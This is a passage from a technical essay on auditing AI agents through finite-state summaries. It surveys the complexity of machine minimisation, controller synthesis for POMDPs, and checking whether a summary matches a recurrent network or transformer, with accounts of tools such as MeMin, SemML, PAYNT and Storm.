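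NP-completeness is less of an obstacle to an audit than it may seem, because a summary can be faithful without being minimal. If a quick heuristic reduces a machine from 400 states to 30 and each merge is legitimate, the result is as faithful as the 25-state minimum, though it takes longer to read. Exact minimality matters when the auditor wants to claim that no smaller summary exists, and a lower bound is often enough to prove this. For example, 25 pairwise incompatible states prove that 25 is the minimum without any search.

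### Where the hardness comes from

Roboticists have studied the problem most closely, for machines they call combinatorial filters. A filter reads a stream of observations and gives an output at each state, such as an estimate of where two people are or the robot's next movement. Its transitions are left blank where an observation cannot occur. The reduced filter must accept every sequence the original accepts and give the same outputs on it. For a strategy, this means the reduced summary must agree with the original on all possible histories.

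Finding the smallest filter and finding the smallest correct plan are both NP-hard. Zhang and Shell (2022), in *A general class of combinatorial filters that can be minimized efficiently*, examine what makes minimizing filters hard. They draw the states as points and join compatible states with lines. A group of mergeable states is a clique, a set of points that are all joined to each other, and the task is to cover the graph with the fewest cliques. Closure adds what they call zipper constraints, which require that if one set of states is merged, the states that follow must be merged too.

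The shape of the compatibility graph and the zipper constraints can each make the problem hard on their own. The original hardness proof reduces from colouring a graph with three colours. Zhang and Shell observe that the filters it produces have no zipper constraints, so their difficulty comes from the compatibility graph alone.

The proof for zipper constraints starts with chordal graphs, in which every cycle of four or more points has a shortcut between two of them. A classic algorithm covers a chordal graph with the fewest cliques in polynomial time. The proof makes an arbitrary graph chordal by adding shortcuts, then uses zipper constraints to ensure that using a shortcut adds more cliques than it saves. For example, a pentagon has five lines and needs two shortcuts. The proof adds a separate chain of points that 15 cliques can cover. If a solution uses either shortcut, the constraints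 force it to use 22 cliques on the chain, seven more than otherwise. The shortcuts cannot save that many, because five cliques, one per original line, already cover the pentagon. The best solution for the chordal graph therefore avoids the shortcuts and also solves the original problem. A fast general method for chordal graphs with zipper constraints would then solve every clique-cover problem quickly.

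The analysis also identifies cases that are easy as long as no zipper constraints apply:

- Chordal graphs, as above, and the larger family of perfect graphs.
- Triangle-free graphs, where no three states are mutually compatible. States can merge only in pairs, and a standard matching algorithm finds the largest number of disjoint pairs.
- Graphs made of disconnected parts, each of which is easy on its own.

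Zipper constraints do not always make these cases hard. Zhang and Shell give an algorithm that first ignores the constraints and then repairs the violations, and they describe a class of filters for which it finds the exact minimum in polynomial time. This class includes three that earlier researchers had found separately, all with chordal compatibility graphs. One of the three consists of filters without missing transitions, where the graph splits into separate cliques, which leaves no choice about which states to merge.

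The graph of the refund machine with the blank cell is also chordal, since its only edges join U to H and H to V. A computer would minimise the machine instantly. The danger for an auditor is that there are two equally small answers, and a fast algorithm would return one with no indication that the other exists.

### Allowing a nondeterministic result

A nondeterministic machine can be smaller still. Zhang and Shell (2021), in *On nondeterminism in combinatorial filters*, allow a filter to have several next states for the same observation and several permitted outputs at one state. The reduced filter must handle every sequence the original handles, and it may give only outputs that the original could have given. One of their examples has 19 states, which can be reduced to 14 with a deterministic filter and 13 with a nondeterministic one. They show that in other cases the gap between the two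 grows faster than any polynomial.

But the search becomes harder. Deciding whether $k$ states are enough is PSPACE-complete when both filters may be nondeterministic, and it remains PSPACE-hard when only the original is. This is true even for $k = 1$. To show this, Zhang and Shell start with a nondeterministic automaton, which accepts a string if at least one path through it ends in an accepting state, and build a filter that outputs green on every string until an end marker arrives. After the marker, the filter can always output blue, and it can also output green if the automaton accepts the string. A one-state filter would have to output green throughout, which is allowed only if the automaton accepts every string. Deciding whether it does is known to be PSPACE-complete.

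In the deterministic case a proposed answer is at least easy to check, but here the check can take a lot of computation. That is a serious drawback for a summary that someone else will have to verify.

Converting a nondeterministic filter into a deterministic one before minimising it does not avoid the difficulty. The new filter needs a state for each set of states the old one could be in, so in general its size grows exponentially, and minimising it is still NP-hard. In the paper, a five-state filter grows to 16 states before it is reduced to a much smaller one.

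Nondeterministic summaries pose a further difficulty for agents that act in the world. Suppose a summary has two possible next states after *verified*. One has a transition for *request* and the other only for *other*. A device running this machine has to pick one of them, and if the state it picks has no transition for the next message, it must go back and choose again. It cannot do that once it has paid a refund. Zhang and Shell (2022) object to ordinary nondeterminism for this reason in *Nondeterminism subject to output commitment in combinatorial filters*, and add that going back would require the robot to store its whole history.

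Keeping track of all the states the machine could be in avoids having to go back, but those states may give different outputs. Zhang and Shell therefore require that all states reachable by the same sequence give the same output. Under this restriction, some filters can still be made smaller than any deterministic equivalent, though the complexity class stays the same as for ordinary nondeterminism. In their main example, a 36-state filter shrinks to 23 states if the result must be deterministic, and to 21 with unrestricted choice between next states.

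The restriction is attractive for a summary because every history still has exactly one action, so the summary can meet even the strictest grade of faithfulness. But the reader has to follow several states at once, which hardly seems worth it to save two states out of 23.

### The smallest machine that fits the data

One could skip the extraction and search directly for the smallest machine that fits a set of recorded behaviour. E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that this is NP-hard as well. The problem is to decide, given a list of input sequences and the output that followed each one, whether a machine with at most $k$ states agrees with the whole list. The proof, which *minimum inferred finite state automaton* (2016) outlines, translates logical formulas into such lists. In these formulas, the variables in each clause are either all plain or all negated.

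Finding the smallest machine consistent with recorded sequences is a form of minimisation with blanks. The sequences form a tree with one state per history, and every history missing from the data is a blank. Each machine consistent with the data is a valid way of merging the tree's states.

Finding a nearly smallest machine is also hard in the worst case. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth proved in 1993 that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a consistent automaton whose size is at most a fixed power of the minimum. If that power were two, for example, the algorithm would have to return at most 100 states when the minimum is ten, and meet the same bound for every other minimum size. The result also applies to summaries, because an automaton that accepts or rejects strings is a controller with two actions.

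Neither theorem applies to L*, because L* chooses its own queries. When a missing entry would leave open whether to merge two histories, L* queries the agent to fill it in. The hardness therefore comes from the gaps in a fixed set of data, and an auditor who can query the agent should do so before spending days on a sophisticated search through a log.

Exact search is still possible on moderate amounts of data. In *Using a satisfiability solver to identify deterministic finite state automata*, Heule and Verwer translate the problem into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true and false values that satisfy the formula. To shorten the search, they first look for a large set of pairwise incompatible tree states, which gives a lower bound on the number of states. They also add redundant conditions that help the solver rule out unworkable assignments early.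 The result is provably the smallest machine that fits the data, but its behavior on histories outside the data is still a guess.

### What solvers manage

Renkin, Schlehuber-Caissier and colleagues (2023), in *The Mealy-Machine Reduction Functions of Spot*, trace exact minimisation with blanks back to 1959. The early methods listed all possible solutions. Later ones removed or added states one at a time, or translated the task into other covering problems. Saarland University's *MeMin*, a tool from 2015, uses a SAT solver instead and works as follows:

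1. Find a large set of pairwise incompatible states with a fast algorithm, and give each its own group. The size of the set is the starting value of $m$.
2. Write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when $m$ groups meet the covering conditions. It has a variable for "state $i$ is in group $c$" and another for "group $c$ leads to group $d$ on observation $z$".
3. If the solver finds a solution, read off the machine. If it proves that there is none, raise $m$ by one and repeat.

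The first solution is a smallest one, because the solver or the lower bound has excluded every smaller size. For the refund machine with the blank cell, U and V form the incompatible set, so $m$ starts at 2 and the first formula has a solution. Larger machines produce very large formulas. With $n$ states, $k$ observations and $m$ groups, the closure condition takes up to $nkm^2$ clauses, or 25 million for 1,000 states, ten observations and 50 groups.

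According to Saarland University, MeMin beats other exact tools by several orders of magnitude on some hard benchmarks and is competitive on most benchmarks even with heuristics that don't guarantee a minimum.

*Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines* (2022) introduced two alternatives, both available in Spot, a software library for automata. One is a SAT-based minimiser that generally uses fewer variables and clauses than MeMin. The other is a heuristic that merges states that would act identically if their open outputs were settled in the same way. In the paper's experiments, the heuristic is generally much faster than exact minimisation, and its machines are often close to the smallest possible size. A few extra states don't make a summary less faithful, so the heuristic is a sensible first choice for a large machine.

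A SAT solver can also help when several machines are equally small. After it finds one, the auditor can set a doubtful entry to a different action and search again for a machine with the same number of states. In the refund example, setting the entry for the early request to *refund* would produce the rule-breaking machine. If equally small machines exist for both actions, the minimum size provides no evidence about which one the agent takes there.

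The most recent tool, *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026), constructs controllers from rules written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "every request eventually gets an answer". It first computes which actions are safe at each point, often several, and then searches this set of permitted behaviours for a small Mealy machine. It extends MeMin's method to arbitrary sets of permitted outputs, which requires extra conditions in the formula because checking pairs of states is no longer enough. For example, if three states permit {ask, reply}, {reply, refund} and {ask, refund}, each pair has an action in common, but no action is permitted in all three. SemML chooses the final outputs only after minimisation, because an early choice can rule out a merge.

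Křetínský and colleagues compared it with two earlier tools, Strix and Spot's ltlsynt, on 1,585 benchmarks from a synthesis competition, with 30 minutes per benchmark. The sizes below count states and transitions together. They are calculated from the average quality scores, which are logarithmic, and each tool's average covers only the benchmarks it solved.

| Tool | Mealy machines built within 30 minutes | Typical size compared with the best machine any tool found |
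|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,391 | 1.2 times |
| Strix | 1,314 | 2.0 times |
| ltlsynt | 1,204 | 2.1 times |

SemML was on average 3.7 times as fast as Strix and 7.3 times as fast as ltlsynt on benchmarks where at least one tool needed more than 30 seconds. Over all benchmarks it was slower than both, because it takes a few seconds to start and every tool finished 924 of the problems in under ten seconds. Part of the difference in size comes from fewer states, but Křetínský and colleagues suspect that the larger part comes from SemML's more compact way of writing transitions.

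These times include building the controller from the rules, a much larger job than shrinking a finished summary, so minimisation will probably rarely be what stops an audit. However, SemML gets its small machines by choosing freely among actions that all satisfy the original rules. If entries in a summary are open because the auditor doesn't know what the agent does, filling them in this way would produce a small machine that describes a different agent.

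## Searching for a small controller that does the task

SemML fills open entries freely, which is a fault in a summary of an agent but not in a controller meant to replace the agent. Someone who only needs the task done can instead ask whether any controller with at most $k$ memory states reaches the goal with a required probability or earns a required reward. Answering this requires a model of the task, such as a POMDP, and does not use the trained agent's behaviour.

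If such a controller exists, the shop can run it instead of the agent, so nobody has to prove that a summary matches a neural network. The auditor also learns that a simple strategy is enough for the task, though the agent's own strategy may still be complicated.

We learn more about the agent from a proof that no small controller can do the task than from finding one that can. Suppose the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.95 in the model, and a search proves that no three-state controller can do as well. Then no three-state summary agrees with the agent on all possible histories, because one that did would also reach the goal with probability 0.95. This conclusion applies only to the kind of controller the search covered. If it covered only deterministic controllers, a three-state summary with random outputs might still be faithful.

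### Why a limit on size helps

Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, compared searching for a small controller with searching for any strategy at all. Their results depend on whether the model lists every state and transition probability or describes the state by variables, with rules for how each variable changes. In the second form, 30 yes/no variables can describe over a billion states. The limit on the controller's size is at most the size of the model's description.

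| Model | Controller of limited size | Any strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Listed states, fully observed, no step limit | NP-complete | P-complete |
| Listed states, partly observed, limited steps | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Listed states, partly observed, no step limit | NP-complete | undecidable |
| Variables, partly observed, limited steps | NP^PP-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Variables, partly observed, no step limit | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

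PP is the class of problems that ask whether more than half of all possible outcomes meet some condition. A problem is in NP^PP if one can guess an answer and then check it by solving PP problems. NP^PP lies between NP and PSPACE.

Under partial observability the limit lowers the complexity because it makes a candidate short enough to write down. A strategy for 50 steps with three observations has about $10^{24}$ entries, while a two-state controller has six. One can also compute how well a written controller performs. Let $v(s,q)$ be the probability of reaching the goal when the environment is in state $s$ and the controller is in memory state $q$. Then

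$$v(s,q) = \sum_z O(z \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, \lambda(q,z))\; v(s', \delta(q,z)),$$

where $O$ gives the observation probabilities and $T$ the transition probabilities. The value is 1 at the goal and 0 wherever the goal is out of reach. With 1,000 environment states and two memory states, that makes 2,000 linear equations, an easy job for a laptop.

Littman and colleagues illustrate such a calculation with a sand castle. Digging produces a moat half the time, and building succeeds with probability 1/2 behind a moat and 1/4 without one. The plan "dig, dig, build" has a moat by the third step with probability 3/4, so it succeeds with probability $\frac34\cdot\frac12 + \frac14\cdot\frac14 = 0.4375$. Even a small controller can succeed with probability 1 by looping until the castle stands.

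Without a size limit, one could try $k = 1$, then $k = 2$, and so on. If some strategy exceeds the required probability of reaching the goal, this search eventually finds a controller that does too. If no strategy does, the search never stops, and because the problem is undecidable, there is no general test for when to give up.

In the first row of the table, by contrast, where the agent observes the full state, the size limit makes the problem harder. Without the limit, standard methods find an optimal strategy in polynomial time. Littman and colleagues attach one action to each node of the controller, so a controller with few nodes has to use the same action in many different states. The difficult part is deciding which states can share an action. The problem becomes easy again once the controller may have as many nodes as the model has states or actions.

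### When checking is as hard as finding

When a model lists its states explicitly, an auditor can accept a controller from anyone, including an untrusted AI system, and compute its value exactly. This is less practical when the model is described by variables, because the equations above have one row per state and there may be billions of states.

With a limited number of steps, checking a supplied controller is PP-complete, which is probably still easier than finding one. Without a step limit, checking is PSPACE-complete, as is finding one. Littman and colleagues prove this with a model that has one action and no randomness, so the only difficulty is working out where the loop eventually leads. An auditor who wants checkable controllers should therefore look for a model with few enough states to list, even if that means leaving out detail.

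Proving that no controller of size $k$ works gives a lower bound on the size of any faithful summary. This is harder than checking a controller that does work, because a working controller is its own proof and a failed search produces no comparably short one.

### A quiz that hides a logic problem

The search is hard even for one memory state. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, sketch the proof, which turns a logical formula into a task. Take the formula

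$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and } (\text{not } A \text{ or } C) \text{ and } (\text{not } B \text{ or not } C).$$

The task is a quiz that goes through the three clauses in order. At each step, the agent observes the name of one variable and answers true or false. If the answer satisfies the current clause, the quiz moves to the first variable of the next clause. Otherwise, it moves to the next variable of the same clause, or the agent fails if none is left. The agent succeeds if it satisfies every clause.

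The observation "A" is the same in the first and second clauses, so a one-state controller must give the same answer both times. Its output table is therefore an assignment of true and false to the variables, and it succeeds exactly when that assignment satisfies the formula. In this example, answering true to A and C and false to B works. Finding a successful one-state controller for any such quiz would mean solving any such formula, which is an NP-complete problem.

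A controller with one memory state per clause always passes the quiz, and writing it down takes no search. It keeps track of its place and gives whatever answer the current clause needs, even if it calls A true in one clause and false in the next. Finding a tiny controller is hard because situations that look alike must share an answer, so an auditor who fails to find one shouldn't conclude that the task itself is difficult.

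The number of observations matters as much as the number of memory states. A quiz with 300 variables has $2^{300}$ one-state controllers, far too many to try one by one.

### Settling for a good controller

Lusena and colleagues show that no fast algorithm can guarantee even a nearly optimal memoryless controller, unless P equals NP. They change the quiz so that failure gives a reward of 1 and success gives a much larger reward, such as 200. Suppose a fast algorithm always found a controller that earned at least 1% of the best possible reward. Whenever the formula has a solution, that controller would have to earn at least 2. Only success gives that much, so the algorithm would again determine which formulas have solutions.

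Even finding a controller guaranteed to do at least as well as the average one is intractable. In the original quiz, success scores 1 and failure scores 0, so if any controller succeeds, the average is above 0 and only successful controllers score at least that much.

These are again worst-case results, and fast methods can still do well on many POMDPs. McCallum's maze, a well-known test problem, needs only one bit of memory for an optimal strategy. An auditor who uses a heuristic can also calculate exactly how good the resulting controller is. The auditor won't know how much better the best controller would be, but for a replacement that often doesn't matter. If the shop needs 99% of valid refunds to go through, a controller that achieves 99.4% is good enough even if 99.7% was possible.

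### Controllers that choose at random

Randomness can partly replace memory. Suppose a device has one of two hidden faults, each equally likely. Fault 1 adds a penalty of 1 per step until the agent applies repair 1, and fault 2 adds a penalty of 2 per step until it applies repair 2. Each step counts 80% as much as the one before, and the agent gets no useful observations. The best deterministic one-state controller always applies repair 2. Its expected total penalty is 3.5, mostly because it never fixes fault 1. A one-state controller that picks repair 1 with probability 0.371 at each step, and repair 2 otherwise, lowers this to 2.43. A controller with two memory states can apply repair 2 and then repair 1, which lowers it to 1.9.

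The example follows a construction from Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*. They study the simplest random controller, which ignores its observations and draws each action from the same distribution. Finding the best controller of this kind is NP-hard, whereas the best deterministic one can be found by testing each action in turn.

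The proof takes a graph and gives the controller one action for each point. The controller receives a penalty whenever it picks the same point, or two connected points, in consecutive steps. Spreading its choices evenly over the largest set of points with no connections between them minimizes the expected penalty. The size of that set can therefore be calculated from the minimum penalty, and finding that size is a standard NP-hard problem.

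A second obstacle is that the best controller may need irrational probabilities. In the repair example, the best probability is $(6\sqrt2 - 7)/4$. The problem for deterministic controllers is in NP because one can write the controller down and check it, but the best controller here can't be written as a list of fractions. Deciding whether a controller can meet a target cost is in PSPACE, and Vlassis and colleagues show that it is at least as hard as SQRT-SUM, the problem of deciding whether a sum of square roots is at most a given whole number. Researchers believe that SQRT-SUM is easy, but nobody has proved that it is even in NP.

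For an audit, the square roots matter mainly when a controller's value is close to the threshold. Rounding a probability such as 0.371 barely changes that value, and an auditor can calculate the rounded controller's value exactly. The NP-hardness is the serious limit, because it concerns which actions to mix.

### Almost certain success

For some tasks, the aim is to succeed with probability as close to 1 as desired. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a "wait" action and a "commit" action. It is like a door with a hidden lock that opens with probability 1/2 on each step the agent waits, and then stays open. Pushing the door before the lock opens breaks it for good.

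A one-state controller that pushes with probability $p$ on each step gets through with probability $(1-p)/(1+p)$, which is 98.0% for $p = 0.01$ and 99.8% for $p = 0.001$. Lowering $p$ brings this probability arbitrarily close to 100%, but it never reaches 100% because a controller with $p = 0$ never pushes.

| Target | Fixed amount of memory | Unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal with probability 1 | NP-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
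| Reach it with probability arbitrarily close to 1 | NP-complete | undecidable |
| Reach it with at least a given probability below 1 | ETR-complete | undecidable |

EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. ETR stands for the existential theory of the reals. ETR-complete problems are as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which puts them between NP and PSPACE.

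The middle row is the new result. Asadi and colleagues show that this problem is in NP by replacing exact probabilities with ranks. An action of rank 0 has ordinary probability, one of rank 1 has a probability proportional to a tiny $\varepsilon$, one of rank 2 to $\varepsilon^2$, and so on. In the door example, waiting has rank 0 and pushing has rank 1. A list of ranks is short and a polynomial-time method can check it, so this approach avoids the irrational numbers that make the last row difficult.

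### No probabilities, or several environments

In a nondeterministic environment, the controller is usually required to reach the goal whatever happens. We can check this without solving equations by drawing a graph of every reachable combination of environment state and memory state, then looking for a dead end or a cycle before the goal. If there are none, every run ends at the goal.

Deciding whether $k$ states are enough for this is NP-complete, even when nothing is random, as in the quiz. Roboticists have built planners that first find a correct plan and then shrink it with the methods for reducing a given machine. The result is correct but may not be the smallest possible, since a different correct plan might have shrunk further.

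A replacement may also have to work at several sites or under several guesses about how customers behave. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, consider a finite set of POMDPs and judge a strategy by its lowest reward across the set. Many finite-state controller problems that are NP-complete for a single POMDP become ETR-complete in this setting.

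Much of the difficulty again comes from randomness. Suppose there are two sites, each with the same two buttons, and a different button gives the reward at each site. A controller that always presses the same button gets nothing at one site, while one that flips a coin gets half the reward on average at both. With many sites and many steps, the search has to find probabilities that balance the rewards across all the environments at once. An auditor who can settle on one credible environment model, or test a few fixed controllers against each model separately, avoids that search.

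### Proving that an observation can go

Dropping an observation is another way to simplify a controller. To find a replacement for an existing system, one removes the observation from the model and searches again. If the search finds a controller that still meets the target, this proves that the task can be done without the observation. It is harder to prove that the existing system doesn't need the observation.

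In the manuscript *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) examines when one can remove an input from a fixed system without changing its decisions. Suppose a refund system reads 30 yes/no facts about an order, and an auditor wants to show that gift wrapping never affects the decision. The auditor must show that the decision is the same with and without gift wrapping for each of the $2^{29}$ (about 537 million) combinations of the other 29 facts. A single pair of orders that differ only in gift wrapping but receive different decisions would disprove the claim.

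Simas proves that this check is coNP-complete when the system is given as a compact circuit instead of a full table. This means a "no" answer always has a short proof, but a "yes" answer may not. Keeping an input requires no proof, even if the input turns out to be useless.

The problem gets harder when some combinations can't occur. If two facts always agree, the auditor can drop either one but not both, and so must make a choice as well as check a claim. Choosing a set of inputs within a budget is then complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, a class that contains both NP and coNP. *Critical* inputs are easier to identify when every combination can occur, because the only smallest set is the set of inputs that can each change a decision on their own.

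In an experiment with a digit classifier, testing underestimated how much of the input the classifier needs. The classifier reads an image as 16 blocks with four possible values each. On 510 distinct test inputs, 11 blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction, but 15 were necessary over all $4^{16}$ (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs. Simas could establish this without trying every input because the classifier is a decision tree. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, so comparing the leaves was enough.

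But most of those 4.3 billion inputs look nothing like a digit, so if the classifier will only receive real digits, the answer may be closer to 11.

A controller can also score well on average while making different decisions from the original. In another of Simas's examples, a vehicle with two hazard sensors should brake on the reading 00, steer on 01 and continue on 10 or 11, and all four readings are equally likely. Without the second sensor, the vehicle cannot distinguish 00 from 01. Braking has the best average score across those two readings, so the vehicle brakes in the quarter of cases where it should steer, and its average score falls from 3.5 to 3. Someone looking for a replacement controller might accept that loss, but it would be false to say that the original system ignores the second sensor.

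*Toward a language-theoretic foundation for planning and filtering* (2018) has a related result for machines with memory. Finding the smallest set of sensor readings with which a given filter still works is NP-hard, and so is finding a set close to the minimum size.

### What current tools do

The number of candidates limits direct search. The refund task has 46,656 possible tables with two memory states, 387 million with three, and 8.9 trillion with four.

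PAYNT, a leading tool for this problem, avoids testing the candidates one by one. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2022), in *Inductive synthesis of finite-state controllers for POMDPs*, describe its method as two nested stages. The outer stage fixes a family of controllers, for example all those with two memory states, and enlarges it by adding memory. The inner stage searches the family and uses two shortcuts:

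- When a candidate fails, PAYNT looks for the entries responsible and discards every candidate that shares them. In the refund example, a session that opens with a request shows that no controller may refund in that cell, which removes 15,552 of the 46,656 tables at once.
- PAYNT also evaluates a whole group of candidates together by pretending that the controller can observe the full state. If even that unrealistically well-informed controller misses the target, so does every candidate in the group.

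In experiments, the method was competitive with solvers that track beliefs (probability distributions over the hidden states), and on several models it found smaller controllers than existing methods. But the family of controllers still grows exponentially with the number of memory states, so the method suits tasks that need only a few.

Belief-based solvers such as Storm can handle larger problems, but their strategies can have more entries than the model has states, as in the 4,517-state strategy for hallway2. *Advances in SAYNT* (Bork, 2024) presents SAYNT, which combines the two approaches. Storm explores the beliefs and turns its strategy into a controller, PAYNT searches for controllers directly, and each can use the other's results. For instance, a good small controller from PAYNT can replace the crude fallback that Storm uses where it stops exploring.

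For the largest models, training a strategy first and then extracting a controller from it currently works better than searching for a controller directly. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues report that their method, Lexpop, outperforms the leading solvers on problems with large state spaces. But when Lexpop produces a three-state controller, a two-state one might also have worked, because Lexpop never searches the two-state controllers exhaustively.

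More recent work lets the user restrict the controller's form as well as its size. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) constrain the controller's structure in addition to specifying the required reward. An auditor could use such constraints to ask for a replacement that reads only approved information. Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* describes a method from the same year that uses PAYNT's techniques to compute controllers for many environments at once.

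A search can end in three ways, and the auditor should report which one occurred. If the tool returns a controller, anyone with the model can check it. If the tool rules out the whole family, then no controller of that size and kind meets the target, provided the tool is correct. If the tool runs out of time, the auditor has learned nothing about whether a small controller exists.

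## Checking that the summary matches the agent

A summary that describes an agent has to match it, though a controller that replaces the agent does not. How much an auditor can prove about the match depends on their access to the agent. If the agent's strategy is a finite table, a program can compare it with the summary exactly, usually in seconds. If the auditor has a neural network's weights, an exact comparison is sometimes impossible and nearly always takes too much computation. If the auditor can only run the agent, tests can put an upper bound on how often the agent and the summary disagree, or prove that they agree under an assumption about how many memory states the agent has.

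### Two finite machines

Bork and colleagues could check their controllers exactly because Storm's strategies were finite tables. The same check is useful when two extractions from one network produce different controllers and the auditor wants to know whether the difference matters. The method, called a product search, runs both machines on the same observations and lists the pairs of memory states they can be in at the same time:

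1. Put the pair of start states on the list.
2. Take a pair from the list and compare the two outputs for each observation. If they differ, stop. The observations that led to this point are a counterexample.
3. If the outputs are the same, add the pair of next states to the list, unless it is already there.
4. Repeat until no unexamined pair remains.

If the search ends without a counterexample, the machines agree on all histories, because every history leads to a pair on the list.

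The four-state refund machine from the section on minimisation had the states U0, U1, V0 and V1. Its comparison with the two-state controller starts at the pair (U0, U) and reaches only three more: (U1, U), (V0, V) and (V1, V). With three observations per pair, twelve comparisons prove that the machines are equivalent. Now suppose that a faulty machine stays in V after a refund. After a verification, the faulty machine and the correct controller are both in V, and both refund the next request. The pair is then (V, U), so the faulty machine refunds a further request while the correct one asks for proof. The search returns the counterexample "verified, request, request".

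For machines with $n_1$ and $n_2$ states and $k$ observations, the search makes at most $n_1 n_2 k$ comparisons. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, gives polynomial-time checks like this one as a reason deterministic automata are so common in model checking. John Hopcroft and Richard Karp found a faster version, which skips any pair whose equivalence already follows from earlier pairs. It expands fewer than $n_1 + n_2$ pairs, so fewer than two million for two machines with a million states each.

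To check agreement on possible histories, the search also tracks the environment's state and tries only the observations the environment can send. For example, the one-state machine that refunds every request differs from the refund controller only on a request in U. The website that checks customers before forwarding their requests never sends a request in U, so the search finds no disagreement.

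An exact check of whether two stochastic controllers are equivalent also takes polynomial time. Each controller's probability for a history comes from multiplying one matrix per step, so linear algebra can test, without listing the histories, whether the two controllers give every history the same probability.

### A recurrent network's weights

No algorithm can determine, for every recurrent network and every automaton, whether the two are equivalent if the network computes with unlimited precision. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) prove this in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* for recurrent language models with ReLU units and probabilistic automata. Both assign a probability to every string, but the automata have finitely many states. ReLU units leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

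The proof builds a network that runs an arbitrary computer program in its hidden state, one step per symbol. The network's probabilities equal those of a one-state automaton that stops or continues with probability 1/2 each, and they change only if the program halts. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent exactly when the program never halts, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide whether a program halts for every program. The network stores the program's memory as the digits of a single number, so it needs unlimited precision. A 32-bit number holds only 16 of the base-4 digits the construction uses.

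Comparing the summary and the agent only on strings of at most $m$ symbols is still EXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it. This result also assumes unlimited precision, and the input size grows with the number of digits in $m$, so a short input can set a limit of $10^{30}$ symbols.

An auditor might check for near agreement by asking whether the network and the automaton give any string probabilities that differ by more than $c$. If the network's probabilities add up to 1, an algorithm can answer this by going through the strings until those checked account for at least $1-c$ of each model's probability. The two probabilities of any remaining string can't differ by more than $c$. However, the question is NP-hard even when the strings have a maximum length. In the proof, the automaton picks one clause of a logical formula at random and reads the string as a list of true and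 false values. If those values satisfy the clause, the automaton is more likely to stop at the end of the list. The difference on some string reaches its largest possible value exactly when the formula has a solution.

The network in this proof has no memory, and a one-state automaton could produce the same probabilities. It needs only two bits per number, so limiting precision doesn't remove the difficulty. Marzouk and de la Higuera argue that the result extends to LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network. The difficulty comes from the automaton, which picks its clause at random, so this proof doesn't cover summaries with deterministic memory updates.

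The largest difference in probability on a single string is also a poor measure for long sessions. If every 50-step session has a probability below one in a million under both models, no difference can exceed one in a million, even if the models assign the highest probability to different actions at every step.

With fixed precision, a recurrent network is a finite machine, so the product search applies. A network with four hidden numbers of four bits each has at most 65,536 states, and a computer can compare it with a ten-state summary in seconds. For the earlier example with 512 bits of hidden state, the search is feasible only if the network can reach very few of its possible states.

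### A transformer's weights

For hard-attention transformers, in which each attention step copies from a single position, checking equivalence is EXPSPACE-complete. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether one such transformer accepts any string is just as hard. Checking a one-state summary that rejects every string is the same problem, so a tiny summary can be as hard to check as a large one.

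The hard cases are the transformers with enormous counters described earlier, which use attention to find the most recent position with a matching address. If every layer looks back but picks the earliest of equally good matches, deciding whether the transformer accepts anything is in NEXPTIME, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. It may therefore be worth looking for types of transformer that cannot build such counters.

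These results hold for fixed precision. In floating-point arithmetic, the sum of several numbers can depend on the order in which the computer adds them, so Bergsträßer and colleagues also assume a fixed order. An auditor should do the same, because a model may add in a different order on different hardware and occasionally choose a different action.

Softmax attention, the kind in common use, makes the problem undecidable if precision may grow with the length of the text. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves this for transformers with two attention layers and no information about the order of the text. A layer that gives every position equal weight computes averages, so it can find what fraction of the text each symbol makes up. The next layer can multiply two such fractions. If each position with a $b$ passes on the fraction of $a$'s and every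 other position passes on zero, the average is the fraction of $a$'s times the fraction of $b$'s.

Such a transformer can test whether the numbers of $a$'s and $b$'s satisfy an equation such as $x^2 = 2y^2 + 1$, which holds for three $a$'s and two $b$'s. It accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide whether such a solution exists for every polynomial equation. Two layers are enough to make the problem undecidable because quadratic equations can express any polynomial equation, but one layer is not enough. The number of bits needs to grow only logarithmically with the text's length.

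A fixed number of bits or a limit on the input length makes the problem decidable. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies encoders, which read a whole text and give one output. If an encoder has a fixed number of bits and its position codes repeat, it cannot tell all long texts apart. Any very long text it accepts therefore contains passages we can cut without changing the result. This means the shortest accepted text is at most exponentially long, so an algorithm can search up to that length.

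The table shows how hard it is to decide whether the network ever disagrees with a one-state summary.

| Network | Bits per number | Input length | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, with ReLU units | unlimited | unlimited | undecidable |
| Recurrent, with ReLU units | unlimited | limited | EXPTIME-hard |
| Softmax transformer with two layers | grows with the logarithm of the length | unlimited | undecidable |
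| Hard-attention transformer that can look back for the latest match | fixed | unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Encoder with repeating position codes | fixed | unlimited | in NEXPTIME |
| Encoder | no restriction | limited | NP-complete |

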